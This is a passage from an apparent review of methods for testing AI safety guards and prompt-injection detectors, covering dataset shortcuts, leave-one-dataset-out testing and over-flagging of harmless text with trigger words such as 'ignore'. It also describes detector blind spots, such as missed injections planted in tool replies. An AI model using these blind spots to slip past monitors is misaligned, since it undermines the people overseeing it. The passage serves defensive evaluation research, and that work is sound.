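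Du and colleagues applied integrated gradients to real sentences. This method estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output by adding up small changes in the output as the input goes from blank to the full text. In 25.3% of MNLI examples, the word that contributed most to BERT's answer was among the top 5% by LMI, and in 66.0% at least one of the three largest contributors was. Du and colleagues do not give the baseline needed to interpret these figures. Words at the top of an LMI list are so common that they probably make up a large part of any sentence, so a model that gave them no special weight would still produce many matches.

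### Word shares in six test sets

Tasawong and colleagues then looked for the effect in WildGuard's ordinary test scores. They measured what percentage of the words in each prompt came from the two lists of 100, and averaged this over the harmless and the harmful prompts in each set. The table shows these averages next to WildGuard's scores (all in %).

| Dataset | Harmless prompts: harmless-associated words | Harmless prompts: harmful-associated words | Harmful prompts: harmless-associated words | Harmful prompts: harmful-associated words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
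|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 34.4 | – | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4 | 13.2 | 36.2 | 13.5 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 94.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5 | 27.6 | 10.6 | 34.7 | 85.1 | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| ORBench | 14.6 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 28.3 | 99.2 | 39.9 | 56.9 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 23.8 | 8.5 | 30.5 | 91.2 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3 | 26.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 95.8 | 58.2 | 72.4 |
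| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 31.2 | 2.5 | 34.3 | 99.0 | 68.8 | 81.2 |

In WildGuard's training data, harmless prompts contain twice as many harmless-associated words as harmful-associated ones. XSTest is the only test set with a similar ratio, and it is also where WildGuard's precision is highest. In the harmless prompts of the other five test sets, harmful-associated words outnumber harmless-associated ones. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that WildGuard wrongly flags harmless prompts when their words differ from those in its harmless training prompts.

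### Other explanations for the scores

The table supports this conclusion only weakly. XSTest and WildGuardTest have the most harmless-associated words in their harmless prompts and the highest precision, but among the other four sets, those with fewer such words always have higher precision. Over all six sets, the rank correlation is 0.43, and a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high about one time in five.

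Precision is also a poor measure for this comparison because it depends on how common harmful prompts are. The published figures allow a rough calculation of the false positive rate for some sets. WildGuard flagged 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (1.2%) and 45 of JailbreakBench's 100 (45%). On ToxicChat, where about 7% of messages are toxic, a precision of 57.4% corresponds to a false positive rate of roughly 5%. ToxicChat's messages contain few of the words associated with the harmless label, but WildGuard labels nearly all the harmless messages correctly.

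Another likely cause of the guards' low precision on ORBench is how its prompts were selected. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones and three other models to vote on whether each result was harmless, which produced 80,000 prompts. Tasawong and colleagues used the hard subset of around 1,000, which contains only prompts that at least three large models had refused. A set chosen this way is difficult for almost any guard. Five of the six guards that Tasawong and colleagues tested had their lowest precision on it, including ShieldGemma, which Google trained on private data.

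Some of the flags may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be up to 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard subset. Selecting the prompts that models refuse would tend to pick out these harmful ones.

WildGuard's high precision on XSTest has a similar problem. Rao and colleagues based many of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's ten categories, such as figurative language and questions about fictional characters' private data. WildGuard may do well because it has learned these kinds of prompt, and the question words may matter little.

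The harmful prompts in *XSTest* are direct evidence that WildGuard does more than count words. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote all 450 XSTest prompts as questions. They made the 200 harmful ones by editing harmless ones as little as possible, for example by changing the thing to be killed from a Python process to a person. (Tasawong and colleagues describe the harmful prompts as commands, but their own word shares suggest that they are questions.) The vocabulary of these prompts resembles that of WildGuard's harmless training data. A guard that relied on vocabulary alone would miss most of them, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. Its recall was lowest on its own test set, whose harmful prompts match the training data most closely. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the adversarial prompts in that set, which means that difficulty mattered more than vocabulary there.

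NemoGuard's results do not fit the explanation either. Tasawong and colleagues used its training data to identify words associated with harmless prompts. These words made up 28.8% of the words in its harmless training prompts and 26.1% in ORBench's, yet NemoGuard's precision was lowest on ORBench, at 46.1%. XSTest's harmless prompts had the share furthest from the training data's, 15.8%, but NemoGuard's precision there was its second highest, at 83.0%.

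Comparing two guards on the same prompts supports the explanation better, because the difficulty and the labels stay fixed. *JailbreakBench* (2024) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, partly to expose defences that only detect keywords. For instance, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. WildGuard flagged 45 of the 100 harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 18, although the two had nearly the same recall. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, however, WildGuard flagged 3 and Llama Guard 3 flagged 7.

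A lower threshold or a broader definition of harm should have made WildGuard flag more prompts on both sets, so neither easily explains the reversal. The form of the prompts might explain it, since XSTest consists of questions and JailbreakBench of commands, but so might WildGuard's training on XSTest-like prompts. Rewriting JailbreakBench's harmless commands as questions would help separate the two explanations. If form is the cause, many of the 45 false alarms should disappear.

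## Test the guard on a dataset built in a different way

Counting words or patterns can only find cues that a person or a program has proposed. Testing the guard on data from a different pipeline can also show that it relies on a cue nobody has identified, because its score should drop if the new data lacks that cue. The drop is harder to interpret, though, because the new data may differ in other ways too.

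### The steps of LODO evaluation

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation runs such a test for every dataset that a developer has. The idea comes from research on models that must work in new settings, and Fomin applied it to classifiers of malicious prompts. It has six steps:

1. Collect the datasets and merge those that share a pipeline.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Train the classifier on all the others, and use only those to choose its threshold and other settings.
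4. Score the dataset from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every dataset has had its turn.
6. Run ordinary cross-validation for comparison: split the pooled texts at random into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate.

The gap is the cross-validation score minus the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score. Cues that identify a dataset help the classifier on a random split. Under LODO, however, the classifier has never seen the held-out dataset, and cues learned from the other datasets may point to the wrong label.

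LODO needs one training run per dataset. That takes minutes for a probe but can take a great deal of compute for a guard that is itself a large language model.

The test is weaker when the same text appears in two datasets. In Fomin's benchmark, 10.5% of the prompts are exact copies across datasets. All of these are harmless, so the LODO scores on harmless prompts are probably a little too high. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use a stricter check on their company's own detector. They group texts that share roughly 80% or more of their five-character sequences and keep each group entirely in either the training data or the test data.

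### The gap in Fomin's benchmark

Fomin trained probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The main probe reads the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Given a random malicious prompt and a random harmless one, it rated the harmless one as more likely to be malicious 4 times in 1,000 in cross-validation and 88 times in 1,000 under LODO.

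The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models from three families. Cross-validation would also have misled a developer choosing between these models. The probe on Qwen 3.5 4B scored slightly higher than the one on Llama under cross-validation (0.998 against 0.996), but well below it under LODO (0.845 against 0.912).

The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on 12 of the datasets. Six of them have an official test split, which allows a direct comparison with LODO. Accuracy equals recall when all of a dataset's prompts are malicious, and 100% minus the false positive rate when all are harmless.

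| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy on its own test split | Accuracy under LODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Instruction overrides | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 91% | – | 78.6% |
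| BIPIA | Instructions planted in documents | 95% | – | 63.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 100% | – | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool replies | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| Enron | Business emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0% | – | 99.6% |

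The Enron result suggests that the probe learned a shortcut, treating email as a sign of an attack. The probe flags 17.4% of Enron's ordinary business emails when Enron is held out of training, but only 0.8% of those in the test split when Enron is included. With Enron held out, most of the emails left in training are attacks from LLMail or BIPIA. Performance on Dolly barely drops when it is held out, probably because the training data still contains OpenOrca, another set of ordinary instructions. Fomin did not test the email explanation, which would require adding harmless emails from a third source.

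Datasets with a single label do not account for the whole gap. Fomin gives a weighted gap of 12.5 points for the five mixed-label datasets other than BIPIA, but the individual gaps vary widely. They are 25.4, 18.0, 2.5 and 1.2 points on the four with official test splits. With BIPIA included, Fomin's figure is 41.1 points, which cannot come from the probe in the table. That probe's accuracy on BIPIA is 63.1%, so its drop there can be at most 36.9 points, and the weighted gap for all six datasets can be at most about 21 points. Probes on two earlier layers scored below 8% on BIPIA, so the figure may come from one of those.

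Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the choice of threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Lowering it to 0.01 for all of them raised the overall F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. The pooled AUC has a similar problem, because it compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may mean the same as 0.6 from another. AUC within a single dataset avoids this, and it was 0.994 for SafeGuard but 0.655 for BIPIA. The probe therefore ranks BIPIA prompts badly, which changing the threshold can't fix.

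A held-out dataset may also contain a kind of attack that no other dataset covers. To test how much this matters, Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, which suggests that training on either AdvBench or HarmBench helps the probe on the other. Accuracy fell much less for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%) and planted instructions (62.3% to 61.6%). For these two categories, training on other datasets of the same attack type had hardly helped, which fits the view that much of what the probe learns is specific to a dataset. But the jailbreak comparison is weaker than it looks, because Qualifire and Jayavibhav also contain jailbreaks and stayed in training.

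Results for a single dataset depend heavily on the underlying model. When InjecAgent was held out, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the dataset's attacks, and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. A good LODO score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how another guard with the same training data would do.

### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin's classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy using features from the sparse autoencoder, and still reached 89.1% using the raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

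Fomin ran two checks for signs that the harm probe uses information about which dataset an example came from. One was to find the directions in activation space that best separate the datasets and measure how much of the probe's weight vector lies along them. These directions accounted for 9.2% of the vector's length, compared with 0.4% for random directions. The overlap is larger than chance would produce, but most of the vector lies outside these directions.

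The other was a measure with the name coefficient retention, which tracks how a feature's weight changes when a dataset is missing from training:

r = min over held-out datasets of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.50 in the full classifier. Without dataset A its weight is 0.46, without B it is 0.52, and without C it is 0.015. The ratios to the full weight are 0.92, 1.04 and 0.03, so r is 0.03. Nearly all of this feature's weight depends on having C in the training data. One feature in Fomin's probe had a retention of 3% when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

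Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if r was at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) qualified on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma 3 27B. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. Someone who only compared these rates would have mistaken these six features for real signs of an attack.

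Retention can misclassify features in both directions. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even though the attacks are real. But a shortcut cue that several datasets share will keep its weight whichever one is left out. Question forms in harmless prompts written by GPT-4 could be such a cue if two of the datasets used similar instructions to generate them. Weight also shifts between features that carry the same information, so a feature may have a low r only because another has taken over its weight.

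Removing the 14 features lowered the average AUC on the mixed-label datasets by 0.1 point, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. They could still contribute to it, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and others can supply the same information. Removing the features raised AUC by 2.8 points on Deepset and lowered it by 2.4 points on Jayavibhav, so they probably hurt performance somewhat on Deepset and helped somewhat on Jayavibhav.

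### Three guards on three test sets

It takes less work to train one guard on each dataset and test each of them on all the test sets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports such results for its guard, LR-GUARD, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained separately on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. In this table, F1 is the average of three training runs, while recall and the false positive rate (FPR) come from one of them. All values are percentages.

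| Training data | Test on Aegis 2.0 | Test on WildGuardMix | Test on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | F1 88.0 (recall 90.3, FPR 16.5) | F1 82.9 (recall 87.9, FPR 17.9) | F1 70.4 (recall 86.2, FPR 4.4) |
| WildGuardMix | F1 82.3 (recall 94.1, FPR 40.1) | F1 88.9 (recall 86.6, FPR 6.1) | F1 69.3 (recall 90.6, FPR 5.3) |
| ToxicChat | F1 79.4 (recall 72.2, FPR 12.4) | F1 73.8 (recall 62.6, FPR 6.6) | F1 83.7 (recall 85.4, FPR 1.4) |

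Comparisons down a column are more informative than comparisons along a row, because the test set stays the same. The WildGuardMix guard's F1 falls by 19.6 points along its row, from its own test set to ToxicChat. But even the guard trained on ToxicChat only reaches 83.7 there, so 5.2 of those points reflect a test set on which every guard scores lower. The remaining 14.4 come from training on other data.

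In every column, the guard trained on matching data has the highest F1, by between 5.7 and 15.1 points. These gaps are too large to be explained by variation between training runs, which is about one point or less. On ToxicChat, both of the other guards have slightly higher recall than the guard trained on matching data, and their F1 is lower only because their false positive rates are three to four times as high. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes the same pattern of high recall and low precision on ToxicChat in probes trained on WildGuardMix.

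These false alarms lower F1 substantially because only about 7% of ToxicChat's messages are toxic. If half of them were, the same recall and false positive rates would reverse the ranking of the two guards, giving an F1 of 92.5 for the WildGuardMix guard and 91.4 for the home-trained one.

In five of the six transfers in the table, the guard has either higher recall and more false alarms than the home-trained guard, or lower recall and fewer false alarms. A different threshold or a broader or narrower definition of harm could produce all five of these trade-offs. Only the ToxicChat guard on WildGuardMix is worse on both measures, with recall 24 points lower and slightly more false alarms. Shortcuts might explain that, but so might a lack of training examples. The training half of ToxicChat has only about 360 toxic messages, and few of them are jailbreaks, which are common in WildGuardMix.

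The three datasets are also not fully independent. WildGuardMix includes prompts from the Aegis makers' earlier selection, which may make transfer between those two datasets look better than it is. The problem is worse in an additional test that Islam and colleagues ran on WildJailbreak, the sister dataset of WildGuardMix. They call this test out-of-domain for the guard trained on WildGuardMix, which scored an F1 of 97.9, nine points higher than on WildGuardMix's own test set. However, about 90% of the prompts in WildJailbreak are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would already score about 95.

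Guards that score similarly on the dataset they were trained on can also score very differently on another. The smaller version of LEG, a lightweight guard from the same research group, scored 86.9 on WildGuardMix after training on that dataset, only two points below LR-GUARD. On ToxicChat it scored 55.3, 14 points below LR-GUARD.

### Older, newer and generated text

In an early experiment of this type in 2023, Lin and colleagues trained one model on each of six older toxicity datasets and another on all six together, then tested them on ToxicChat. F1 for the single-dataset models ranged from 0 for a dataset of movie reviews to 51.6 for ConvAbuse, which consists of conversations with chatbots and so is closest to ToxicChat in form. Two of these models had a higher F1 than the model trained on all six datasets (42.7). Adding more datasets does not help if most of them are unlike the text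 the guard will judge.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the accuracy of released guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, WildGuard from 87.1% to 41.5%, Llama Guard 3 8B from 51.1% to 24.8%, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B from 56.2% to 49.7%.

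About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. This difference in label mix is enough to lower the accuracy of any guard that rarely flags anything. Over both sets, Llama Guard 3 8B was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones. If these rates had been the same on each set, its accuracy would have been about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, so the label mix explains nearly all of its drop. By the same calculation, the label mix explains only 3 points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop.

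The rest of Qwen3Guard's drop could have several causes. Young wrote the new prompts to look like ordinary professional questions, and some may actually be ordinary. Many policies would allow one of the printed examples, a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Young also suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts, but concedes the data cannot prove it.

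Comparisons of generated text with human-written text have similar problems. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard on GPT HateCheck, a set of hateful and harmless statements written by a language model. The two guards' average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and the harmless class) was 0.92. On a collection of ten human-labeled datasets, largely of social media posts, they scored 0.77 and 0.74.

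Machlovi and colleagues suspect that the guards have adapted to the predictable style of generated text. To support this, they fine-tuned their own guard on a tenth of GPT HateCheck, and it caught up with the others on the rest. This shows that the set is uniform enough to learn from a small sample. But both guards scored only 0.56 on OffensiveLang, another set they describe as synthetic, so generated text is not always easy for guards.

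The labels in the human-written collection are a more likely source of trouble. Machlovi and colleagues had to translate ten labelling schemes into "safe" and "unsafe", and the tweets labelled unsafe include one about eating yellow snow as a child and another reporting that police fired tear gas at a crowd calling for peace. A guard that labels these tweets safe loses points, even though most policies would consider that the right answer.

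### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

The largest drop in this literature is in *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), a report on a guard made of three small networks. For comparison, the researchers also tested ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector with 184 million parameters. It had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 texts that a language model had generated for the project, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The researchers interpret this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

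A change of task better explains the zero on JailbreakBench. ProtectAI v2 detects prompt injection. The 50 texts contain injections and jailbreaks, but the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are plain requests, with no attempt to override instructions. In Fomin's benchmark, ProtectAI v2 caught every attempt to extract a password and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but flagged none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Such a detector would get an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench even if it had memorised nothing.

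The numbers are also less precise than they look, since 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Neves and colleagues describe the JailbreakBench scores as the best F1 over all thresholds, but a score of 0.000 cannot be the best, because flagging all 200 prompts would give 0.667. GuardNet's score of 0.714 is only slightly above 0.667, with false alarms on 53% of the harmless prompts.

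### Guards that someone else trained

LODO requires retraining, so it can't be used on a released guard. The alternative is to find out what the guard was trained on and choose test sets accordingly. Liu (2026) did this for prompt injection detectors, including ProtectAI v2, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

Liu needed harmless texts like those a detector sees inside an AI agent. Two test suites for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without any attack and recorded the tools' replies, which are therefore harmless. Liu then ran the same calls with planted instructions and labeled every reply that changed as harmful.

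ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless replies from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, compared with 3.8% of ordinary text from emails, web pages and software documentation. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 0.5% of the injections in AgentDojo. It therefore transfers badly within its own task, which the JailbreakBench result could not have shown.

The 15 detectors' recall rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01). Even between the two agent suites, the correlation was only 0.28. False positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections but 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Its public training data contains 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA.

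Liu also used PIGuard to test whether familiar attacks or familiar formats matter more. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short, standalone prompts. Liu planted all 62 in product names that τ-bench's tools return. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those it hadn't. With only nine unseen instructions, the test could have missed a modest benefit from having seen an attack before, but there is no sign of a large one. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs but on none of these benchmarks, caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench.

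A detector may miss an attack in an unfamiliar format because it never learned to find an instruction inside a long record, rather than because it relies on a shortcut. The false alarms on harmless replies are stronger evidence of a shortcut, because those replies contain no instructions. PIGuard, for example, gave the highest possible score to a reply that only confirmed a password change.

### How to choose the held-out data

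The studies above mostly changed several things at once: the pipeline, the policy (the definition of harm behind the labels), the type of attack and often the label mix. To learn whether a guard relies on cues from the pipeline that built its training data, a developer should change the pipeline and keep the rest as constant as possible.

| Design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
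| Random split of one dataset | Nothing systematic | Pipeline, policy, attack type |
| One attack family held out, harmless texts from one pool | Attack family and its wording | Policy, source of harmless texts |
| Known attacks in a new kind of document | Format around the attack | Attack instructions, policy |
| New dataset with new labels under the guard's policy, matched by attack type | Pipeline | Policy, attack type |
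| New dataset with its own labels | Usually all of them | Nothing reliably |

The second design is common and can make a detector look better than it is. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from a single pool, split at random. If that pool has a recognisable style, the detector could flag anything that lacks it and still get nearly perfect scores. Testing on harmless prompts from another source would show whether it does this.

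For a test of the pipeline, the fourth design is the most useful. A developer could carry it out as follows:

1. Group the available datasets by pipeline, whatever their names. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak belong in one group, and so do two datasets built from the same templates or with the same generation instructions.
2. Choose a held-out group that contains both harmful and harmless texts from the same source. Otherwise a drop in recall and a rise in false alarms may have different causes.
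3. Keep only the attack types that the guard's training data covers. For a guard that trained on plain requests, this means leaving out planted instructions and testing them separately.
4. Have people label the remaining texts again under the guard's own policy, without seeing the original labels or the guard's answers.
5. Fix the threshold in advance, and report recall, the false positive rate and AUC for each dataset.
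6. If possible, train a second guard on the held-out group's own training data and test it on the same texts, as in the columns of the LR-GUARD table. This shows how much of the drop is due to difficult texts.

Step 4 is the most laborious. *Shieldstral* (2026) notes that public safety datasets divide harm into different categories. It describes a guard whose input includes a written question about the content. With such a guard, a developer can state the test set's policy in the question and keep the original labels, but this works only if the guard follows the question closely, which also needs testing. For other guards, a sample is enough. With 500 harmless texts, an observed false positive rate of 5% is accurate to within about two percentage points.

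Holding out more than one kind of harmless text also helps. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses two tests for injection detectors, one that includes harmless prompts resembling attacks and one that doesn't. If false alarms rise only in the first test, attack-like wording is a more likely cause than the change in data source.

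## Test harmless text that contains attack words

A low score on a new dataset does not show which cue misled the guard. A more specific test checks whether the guard relies on trigger words, which are common in attacks or harmful requests but also occur in harmless text. Flagging harmless text because it contains these words is called over-defence. For example, many prompt injections tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, so a detector may learn to flag "ignore" even when someone asks whether to ignore a warning in their code. Guards against harmful content have their own trigger words, such as "bomb" in Islam and colleagues' example, "How can I not bomb the test at school?"

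Researchers build this test by finding words that are frequent in attacks and writing harmless sentences that need them. They then compare the guard's false positive rate on these sentences with its rate on ordinary harmless text. The comparison is necessary because a guard that flags half of all harmless text would flag about half of the test sentences even if the attack words had no effect.

### NotInject

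In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set for prompt injection detectors, NotInject, that many later papers use. They worked in four steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in public collections of attacks, and separately in collections of harmless prompts.
2. They subtracted each word's rank among attacks from its rank among harmless prompts. A word that is 40th in attacks and 3,000th in harmless prompts scores 2,960. The highest scorers became candidates.
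3. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that it did not consider typical of attacks. Three people with security expertise rated the rest from 1 (rare in attacks) to 5 (frequent), and words that averaged above 3 stayed.
4. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model and then people checked that they were harmless.

Unlike local mutual information, a rank difference is close to zero for words that are common everywhere, so it picks out words with more content. But these words come from public datasets, so a guard trained on other data may react to different ones.

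The table shows the 2024 detectors' scores in percent. The ordinary text comes from WildGuard's test set and Lakera's PINT benchmark, and the attacks come from PINT and BIPIA.

| Detector | False positives, ordinary text | One trigger word | Two | Three | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 73.2 | 97.3 | 100 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 65.4 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
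| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 23.9 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 20.4 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 9.2 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 21.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 28.3 |
| InjecGuard | 14.3 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 77.4 |

ProtectAI v2 shows the clearest sign of over-defence. Prompt Guard, Deepset and Fmops flagged nearly all of NotInject, but they flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary text too, so trigger words can explain only part of their false alarms. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one NotInject sentence, but it missed most of the attacks. Li and Liu compare accuracy on NotInject with the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison is misleading because NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that flags nothing would score 100%.

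The gap also depends on which harmless text is the baseline. ProtectAI v2 flagged 2.8% of PINT's harmless texts but 24.8% of WildGuard's, and the second rate is about the same as its rate for sentences with one trigger word. The subject matter also changes with the number of trigger words. The sentences with one trigger word include 58 everyday questions and 16 technical ones, while those with three include 19 everyday questions and 41 technical ones. Some of the rise in the flag rate from one trigger word to three may therefore come from the subject matter.

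### How InjecGuard reduced the error

Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, is a small text classifier. (PIGuard, the detector that did badly on agents' tool replies, is a later version of it.) Their training method, Mitigating Over-defense for Free, finds trigger words without using NotInject:

1. Train a first version of the classifier.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the classifier flags reveals a bias.
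3. Have GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences that contain one, two or three of these tokens.
4. Add the sentences to the training data and train a new version from scratch.

With 1,000 generated sentences, false positives on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%. False positives on ordinary text fell from 18.6% to 14.3%, and recall rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. When Li and Liu continued to train the first version instead of starting again, false positives on NotInject fell only to 31.9%.

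Increasing the number of sentences from 500 to 2,000 reduced the share of NotInject that the detector flagged from 25.4% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on their test sets, so the published result is slightly better than it would be on fresh data.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and NotInject from the same instructions, so the retrained detector may partly have learned to recognise sentences written that way as harmless. On PINT's set of difficult harmless texts, false positives fell by only about a quarter, from 12.1% to 8.9%, compared with nearly two thirds on NotInject.

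An earlier change to the training data had the opposite effect. Li and Liu added 435 attacks written by GPT-4o-mini in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, and the false positive rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. The new attacks may have strengthened the link between trigger words and the harmful label, or the classifier may have started to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of an attack, since all the added texts were attacks.

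### What later detectors score

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Meta's second Prompt Guard flagged 11.5% of the harmless sentences with three trigger words, while the first flagged all of them.

Most guards against harmful content flag almost nothing in NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight, and seven flagged no more than 4% of the sentences, whether these contained one, two or three trigger words. The exception, Granite Guardian, flagged 1.8%, 5.3% and 10.6% respectively. They also describe WildGuard as more defensive when trigger words accumulate, but it flagged 1, 1 and 3 sentences out of 113 at each level, and that increase could easily be chance.

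These guards do not look for injections, so "ignore" is unlikely to trigger them. PHTest suits them better because its harmless prompts contain words that suggest harm, as in "how to kill a mosquito". On PHTest, Lek and colleagues found false positive rates of 26.7% for the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, 23.0% for WildGuard, 19.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard, 12.1% for their own LLaDA-Guard and 5.2% for Llama Guard 3. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench (2.2%) and 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.4%), a difference that could be due to chance.

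A detector can also get a low false positive rate on NotInject by being trained on it. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on LLMail and BIPIA, and it flagged 65.2% of NotInject. Adding NotInject sentences to the training data reduced this to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730.

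Handwritten rules can cause over-defence too. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a rule-based detector that flagged 3 of NotInject's 339 sentences. Adding a component that matches synonyms raised the count to 13. The component pairs verbs such as "show" with nouns such as "instructions", so it flagged a request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

### CAPTURE

NotInject consists of short, isolated sentences. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) instead places trigger words in requests to assistants for shopping, travel, films, shares, Covid and Python programming. Each prompt has an ordinary question joined to a second request by a linking phrase. In the attacks, the second request is malicious and the linking phrase avoids obvious attack wording. The harmless prompts have a safe second request and use trigger words from NotInject in the linking phrase. GPT-4o wrote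 most of the material.

Kholkar and Ahuja report totals of 1,274 attacks and 339 harmless prompts for training, and 641 attacks and 171 harmless prompts for testing and validation. These counts seem to apply to each assistant separately, because the results include a miss rate of 99.84%, which requires at least 600 attacks.

ProtectAI v2 flagged between 27% and 82% of the harmless prompts, depending on the assistant, and missed between 15% and 31% of the attacks. Prompt Guard missed no attacks but flagged nearly every harmless prompt except those about Python, of which it flagged 24%. GPT-4o did better, flagging 3% to 13% of the harmless prompts and missing 7% to 16% of the attacks, but it had an advantage because it had written the prompts.

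InjecGuard's results are probably a mistake. For five of the six assistants, it missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts. A detector that is wrong almost every time separates the two classes almost perfectly, so someone may have swapped its labels. The same error would explain why Fmops, which flagged 94% of the prompts in NotInject, flagged nothing here.

CAPTURE has no harmless prompts without trigger words, so it can't show how many false alarms the words cause. Attacks also often start with a question and then switch to another request, and a detector may react to that pattern instead of the trigger words. Some of the wording is unnatural. One Python question continues with "Also, once that's obeyed", which few users would write.

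### Position, trigger words and topic

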